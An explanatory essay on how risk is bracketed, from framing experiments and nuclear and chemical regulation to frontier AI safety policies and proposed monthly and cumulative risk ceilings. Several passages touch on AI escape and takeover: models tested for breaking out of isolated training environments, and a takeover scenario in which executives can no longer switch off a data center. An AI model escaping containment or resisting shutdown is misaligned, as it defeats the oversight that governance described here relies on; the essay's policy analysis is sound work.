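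Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, found that some other people, like the colleague, rejected a single gamble but accepted repeated play. Yet when one gamble was singled out from a larger group, people tended to judge it by itself. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, asked people to choose between two lotteries and to name the lowest price at which they would sell each. The researchers described the lotteries as being played once, 10 times or 100 times. With a single play, people often chose one lottery but put a higher price on the other. This reversal was less common when the description mentioned many plays.

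Giving different answers to one bet and to a hundred is not necessarily a mistake, because the two are objectively different prospects, as Moher and Koehler (2010) point out in *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance*. They see a more direct violation of standard decision theory when people face an identical sequence of decisions but choose differently depending on whether they see the decisions separately or together. The flood experiments come close to this stricter test, because everyone in an experiment faced the same risk in each round and only the description varied.

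Samuelson's colleague became bolder when he considered the bets together, while participants in the flood experiments became more cautious. Over a long series of favorable bets, the wins make up for the losses, but every additional year of exposure to flooding raises the chance of at least one flood. Extinction is more like the flood, except that nobody is left to recover afterwards. If losing any one of Samuelson's bets ended the series and wiped out all earlier winnings, the chance of getting through a hundred bets would be less than one in 10^30.

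Most participants in these studies were students or members of online panels, so the results are weak evidence about how officials decide. Expertise alone may not help much, since Redelmeier and Tversky found that physicians also made different choices for an individual patient than for a group of similar patients. Government agencies have analysts who can convert an annual risk into a cumulative one, but that helps only if someone asks them to. A direct test would give officials otherwise identical briefings about a possible catastrophe, half stating the risk per year and half per century.

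### Extinction compared with near-extinction

Someone who judges the probability correctly may still misjudge the size of the loss. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Parfit's comparison of near-extinction and extinction. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the first two or the last two differed more in badness.

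The table shows how many thought the bigger difference was between losing 80 percent and losing everyone. Different people read each version.

| Version | UK adults | US adults | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
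| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The answers to the basic question don't show that people ignore the size of a loss. In a world of eight billion, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people, and the second kills 1.6 billion more. Anyone who counts only people now alive should say the first loss is worse. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences, which fits the higher figures for zebras and the reminder. The result for sterility is less secure, because the increase among US adults could be due to chance.

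The reminder draws attention to the future and also states that extinction would leave humanity without one. As in the seat-belt study, some people may have responded to the hint. In the last version, participants are also told that humanity will recover from the smaller catastrophe, which the basic question doesn't specify. Someone who expected the survivors never to rebuild would have less reason to see a great difference between losing 80 percent of people and losing everyone. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a better future from the effect of a guaranteed recovery.

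Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how probable extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent among 185 people in the United States and 40 percent among 143 in China. Their median estimates of the actual risk were 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. A risk of 30 percent over a century is about 0.36 percent a year. The survey did not test whether people asked about a single year would name a threshold near that, and the seat-belt and flood results suggest that they might not.

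In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million before answering it about human extinction. Because the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, someone who would give top priority to a 10 percent risk to the city should do the same for a risk to humanity of about 0.001 percent, if only the number of deaths mattered. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for giving extinction top priority, but only from 20 to 9.5 percent. It had no detectable effect on how people ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other current concerns.

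Teaching people to calculate expected value didn't change those priorities either. After 10 to 15 minutes of training, participants' median threshold was 20 percent, compared with 22 percent for those without training. The trained participants' median estimate of the risk was lower, at 5 percent compared with 12 percent. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, though they acknowledge that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction.

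The answers did depend on whether people considered extinction alone or alongside other problems. In one survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. In another, 251 people ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The surveys used different people and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a poll that asks about extinction alone may greatly overstate how much the public would give up to prevent it.

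## The units that regulators and AI developers use

Nuclear and chemical regulators mostly began with units small enough to examine separately, such as one reactor or one substance. Some later adopted wider units because of accidents and new evidence. AI developers now face a similar choice between narrow and wider units.

### From one reactor to a whole site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, partly in response to the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Under its policy statement, accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of prompt death from other accidents, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer. The statement also proposed keeping the probability of a large release of radioactive material below one in a million per year of reactor operation. The commission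 later used a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for the probability of serious damage to the core.

A single reactor is a workable unit because engineers can trace which combinations of failed pumps, valves and power supplies would damage its core. But a limit on each reactor's risk doesn't limit the total risk. If 400 reactors, roughly the number operating worldwide, each had a one in 10,000 annual chance of core damage, one such accident would happen every 25 years on average. Building 400 more like them would double the rate without any reactor exceeding the limit.

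A limit for each reactor also does not account for accidents that spread from one reactor to another. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to several of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three cores melted. Hydrogen from reactor 3 leaked through shared pipes into reactor 4's building and exploded there, although reactor 4 had no fuel in its core at the time.

Suppose each of six reactors has a one in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least three cores are damaged in the same year is about one in 50 billion. If a tenth of each reactor's risk comes from floods that would damage all six cores, the chance is at least one in 100,000, or about 500,000 times as high. Each reactor's total risk is the same in both cases, so each still meets the limit.

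Fukushima led to more work on the risk of whole sites. In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency published *Technical Approach to Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Multiple Reactor Units*, which covers hazards that strike several reactors at once and equipment that reactors share. Such a method can estimate a site's total risk, but a regulator still has to decide how much is acceptable. If the regulator applied the one-in-10,000 limit to the whole site, each reactor at a six-reactor site would have to be about six times as safe as a reactor alone on its site.

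### From one substance to a mixture

The European Union's main chemicals law, the REACH regulation of 2006, requires companies to register each substance they make or import at a tonne or more a year. For larger quantities, they must also assess the substance's safety, for example by comparing people's exposure with a level that should cause no harm.

But people encounter many substances at once. In a 2002 laboratory study, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp found that a mixture of eight chemicals that weakly mimic the hormone estrogen had a clear effect, even though each chemical's concentration was too low to have a detectable effect alone.

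US pesticide law had already begun to account for mixtures. The National Research Council's 1993 report *Pesticides in the Diets of Infants and Children* criticized how regulators protected children. Three years later, the Food Quality Protection Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to consider the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. The agency then assessed organophosphates, a family of insecticides that harm the nervous system, as a group.

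The simplest way to combine exposures to similar chemicals is to divide each exposure by its safe level and add the results. If someone's exposure to each of ten similar insecticides is 30 percent of the safe level, each insecticide passes when assessed separately, but the combined exposure is three times the safe level.

In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the European Commission proposed looking at a "mixture assessment factor" for REACH. This would divide the limit for every substance by a fixed number to leave room for the others. With a factor of five, each substance would be limited to 20 percent of its safe level. Ten similar substances at that limit would still add up to twice the safe level, while two would add up to only 40 percent of it.

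Officials could then keep judging one substance at a time. This makes the factor a practical response to Stefánsson's result that a planner can approve every part of a plan but reject the plan as a whole. How well the factor works depends on the accuracy of a guess about how many substances people will encounter together.

### Models, training runs and stages

AI developers' safety policies usually start from a single model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to evaluate models during training and before and after deployment, and to stop development if a dangerous capability appears before suitable protections are ready.

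OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the requirement also applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. The company prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". These criteria favor decisive risks over accumulative ones. A slow harm that people could reverse at every stage might not meet the last criterion, even if many such harms together could leave society fragile.

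A test for new risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer must act only when a model adds at least one percentage point to the risk posed by earlier models. Ten successive models that each add 0.9 points would all pass, although together they add nine points. If the developer instead compared every model with the world at a fixed date before the first one, the second model would fail the test because the total increase would be 1.8 points.

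eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. The company continued to rate individual models that autumn. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, Astra became the first model that the company designated Critical, because of its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. These ratings describe what a model can do. They are not probabilities, so nobody can add them up to find the total risk from both models.

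OpenAI has also begun to use smaller units than the model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run can continue. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some results over others.) Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability can bring unexpected behavior, which makes it hard to build a case as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

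OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into three stages:

- **Research:** OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in isolated environments.
- **Internal deployment:** employees use it for practical work.
- **External deployment:** people and organizations outside the company can use it.

An OpenAI model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure that a model will behave as intended. The model's alignment matters more once it has wider access. OpenAI says that an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed that isolation alone was not enough. It now trains frontier models without live internet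 access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

Reviewing each stage covers dangers that arise before release, which a rule for deployment alone would miss, but it doesn't limit the total risk across stages or models.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also sets capability thresholds for models. It calls for a review of the safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches a relevant threshold. For advanced AI research capabilities, it extends such reviews to large-scale internal use.

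### Reports on several models

Anthropic uses a wider unit in its regular risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses several models together and divides the analysis by threat model, meaning a particular way harm could occur. In its analysis of misalignment, the company considers its own use of the models separately from customers' use.

The August report also described a failure that a review of one model could easily have missed. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains that filters against biological weapons requests had been off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate models' answers. About 50,000 contractors had access, and the gap affected nearly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic rechecked them and found no clearly worrying misuse, but it concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely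 to exist and raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible.

The fault was in a shared platform and lasted for months, so a report covering several models over a period was a good place to look for it. Anthropic commits to such a report every three to six months. But ratings in words are hard to add up, because five risks that are each "low but not negligible" might total 0.5 percent or 20 percent.

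Reporting on a wider unit doesn't by itself limit the risk. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also says that the company's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

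### What the EU regulates

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Two models that each used 60 percent of that amount would both fall below the threshold, though the European Commission can designate models on other grounds.

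Providers must assess and reduce the systemic risks of these models. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay, so the Act uses the incident as a second unit. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain. Even a clear duty would reveal a danger only after an incident, which is too late if the first serious incident is an existential catastrophe.

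OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the EU's rules and a Californian law, applies to covered models the company has deployed externally. It applies to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. If a company keeps its most capable models for its own research, a rule based on external deployment could miss much of the danger.

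These rules are good evidence about which units organizations can work with. A regulator can inspect a reactor, a company can test a model, and a review board can stop a model from moving to the next stage. But the rules are weak evidence that total risk is acceptable, because the total can vary widely even when everyone follows them. Ten companies that followed the same framework perfectly could create ten times as much risk as one.

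### A ceiling on each month's risk

A limit stated as a probability over a period would at least make it possible to add the risks together. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes such a limit as the last and most demanding of four options for slowing AI development. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk a company will create over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company to stay below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month.

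The AI Futures Project compares a risk of 1 percent a month with US aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times as high, and the harm would be far worse than a plane crash.

The table shows the total risk if every company is exactly at the ceiling every month. It assumes that the companies' risks are independent.

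| Months at the ceiling | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 30% |
| 18 | 17% | 42% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% |
| 60 | 45% | 84% |

Three companies can follow the rule every month and still have a 60 percent combined chance of causing a catastrophe within two and a half years. This cumulative risk is explicit in the proposal. In its main example, the 18-month takeoff that Gan's models also use, the ceiling would reduce the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent. The AI Futures Project translates the 40 percent into an average of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies.

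That translation applies to a period of about 18 months. If the rule extended development to 30 months, the average would have to fall to about 0.57 percent to keep the total at 40 percent. The ceiling could be higher than the average, because the early months would probably be less dangerous.

A monthly ceiling on hazard can increase total risk. Suppose AI development takes ten months at full speed, and each month adds 0.015 to the cumulative hazard through state risk and 0.025 through step risk. The cumulative hazard is 0.4, which gives a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose a regulator then limits the monthly hazard to 0.02, and companies comply by working at a fifth of the speed. Step risk falls to 0.005 a month, but state risk stays at 0.015 a month and development takes 50 months. The cumulative hazard rises to 1.0, which gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

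This example assumes that nobody uses the extra 40 months to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports simulations in which the effect of a ceiling ranges from a 24-point increase in the probability of catastrophe to a 74-point decrease, depending on how safety research works.

Monthly estimates would also be hard to make. The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover might happen in many steps, so even its date would be unclear. One could date it from when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data center, or from when a billion people are dead, by which point governments might no longer be able to intervene.

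A company's monthly estimate leaves out some harms. For example, a company might keep its own risk low this month while developing a model that a less careful rival later steals. The rule might also give companies too little reason to fund safety research that would reduce risk only in later years. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power would be easier to apply equally, but it would be a less accurate measure of the danger.

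### When a ceiling and a deadline can both hold

Slowing down also gives rivals time to catch up, so a government may want to promise a limit on delay as well as on risk. Gan studies when a government can keep both promises. The limit on risk is a ceiling on the hazard in each month. The limit on delay is a deadline that requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so an 18-month takeoff may last at most 30 months.

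Whether both promises are possible depends on how productive safety research is. As in Gan's compute-allocation model, the assumed productivity is the one at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk in the AI Futures Project's example from 75 to 40 percent. The calculation then compares how much safety knowledge the final AI model needs with how fast a company can produce it:

T ≥ ln(h/c) ÷ (a × m)

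T is the length of the takeoff in months, h is the final model's monthly state hazard without any safety knowledge, and c is the ceiling. m is the fastest possible monthly growth in safety knowledge at the assumed productivity, and a is the true productivity as a share of the assumed productivity.

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The final model's hazard without safety knowledge is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

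This fits within 30 months. If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, however, the reduction takes at least 34 months, and no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Meeting both requires at least about 57 percent of the assumed productivity, so a government that cannot rule out a lower figure cannot guarantee both.

Meeting this condition is not enough, because a company also needs computing power to develop the AI. Gan examines a plan called "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance its models. It then repeats the 18-month path it would have followed at full speed. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so the path uses an eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

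This plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work. But under this plan, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the government could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, 7.5 months of initial learning would be enough and the five-year loss would be 4.1 percent.

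The plan relies on early safety research still being useful for much more capable models. If half of that knowledge is lost as models improve, learning first works only if safety research is more productive than assumed. With that much loss, waiting for better models to study can make research more useful, but a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of Gan's ceiling. At full speed, the hazard passes that ceiling after about 13 months.

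Even where both promises hold, the total risk can still vary widely. A hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's simulations, learn-then-replay has a total risk of 8 percent at the lowest productivity for which it works, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. Most of the protection comes from the plan, and a company could follow a much worse plan without exceeding the ceiling.

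Gan suggests that a limit on cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly. To keep the risk over 30 months to 10 percent, three companies could together add at most about 0.105 to the cumulative hazard. Spread evenly, that is about 0.12 percent a month for each company, roughly an eighth of the AI Futures Project's example. A company could use less of its share early and more later, when development is more dangerous.

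If a company used up its share in month 20, it would have to halt further training and take its existing models out of use to stay within the limit, because those models would still carry a state risk every month.
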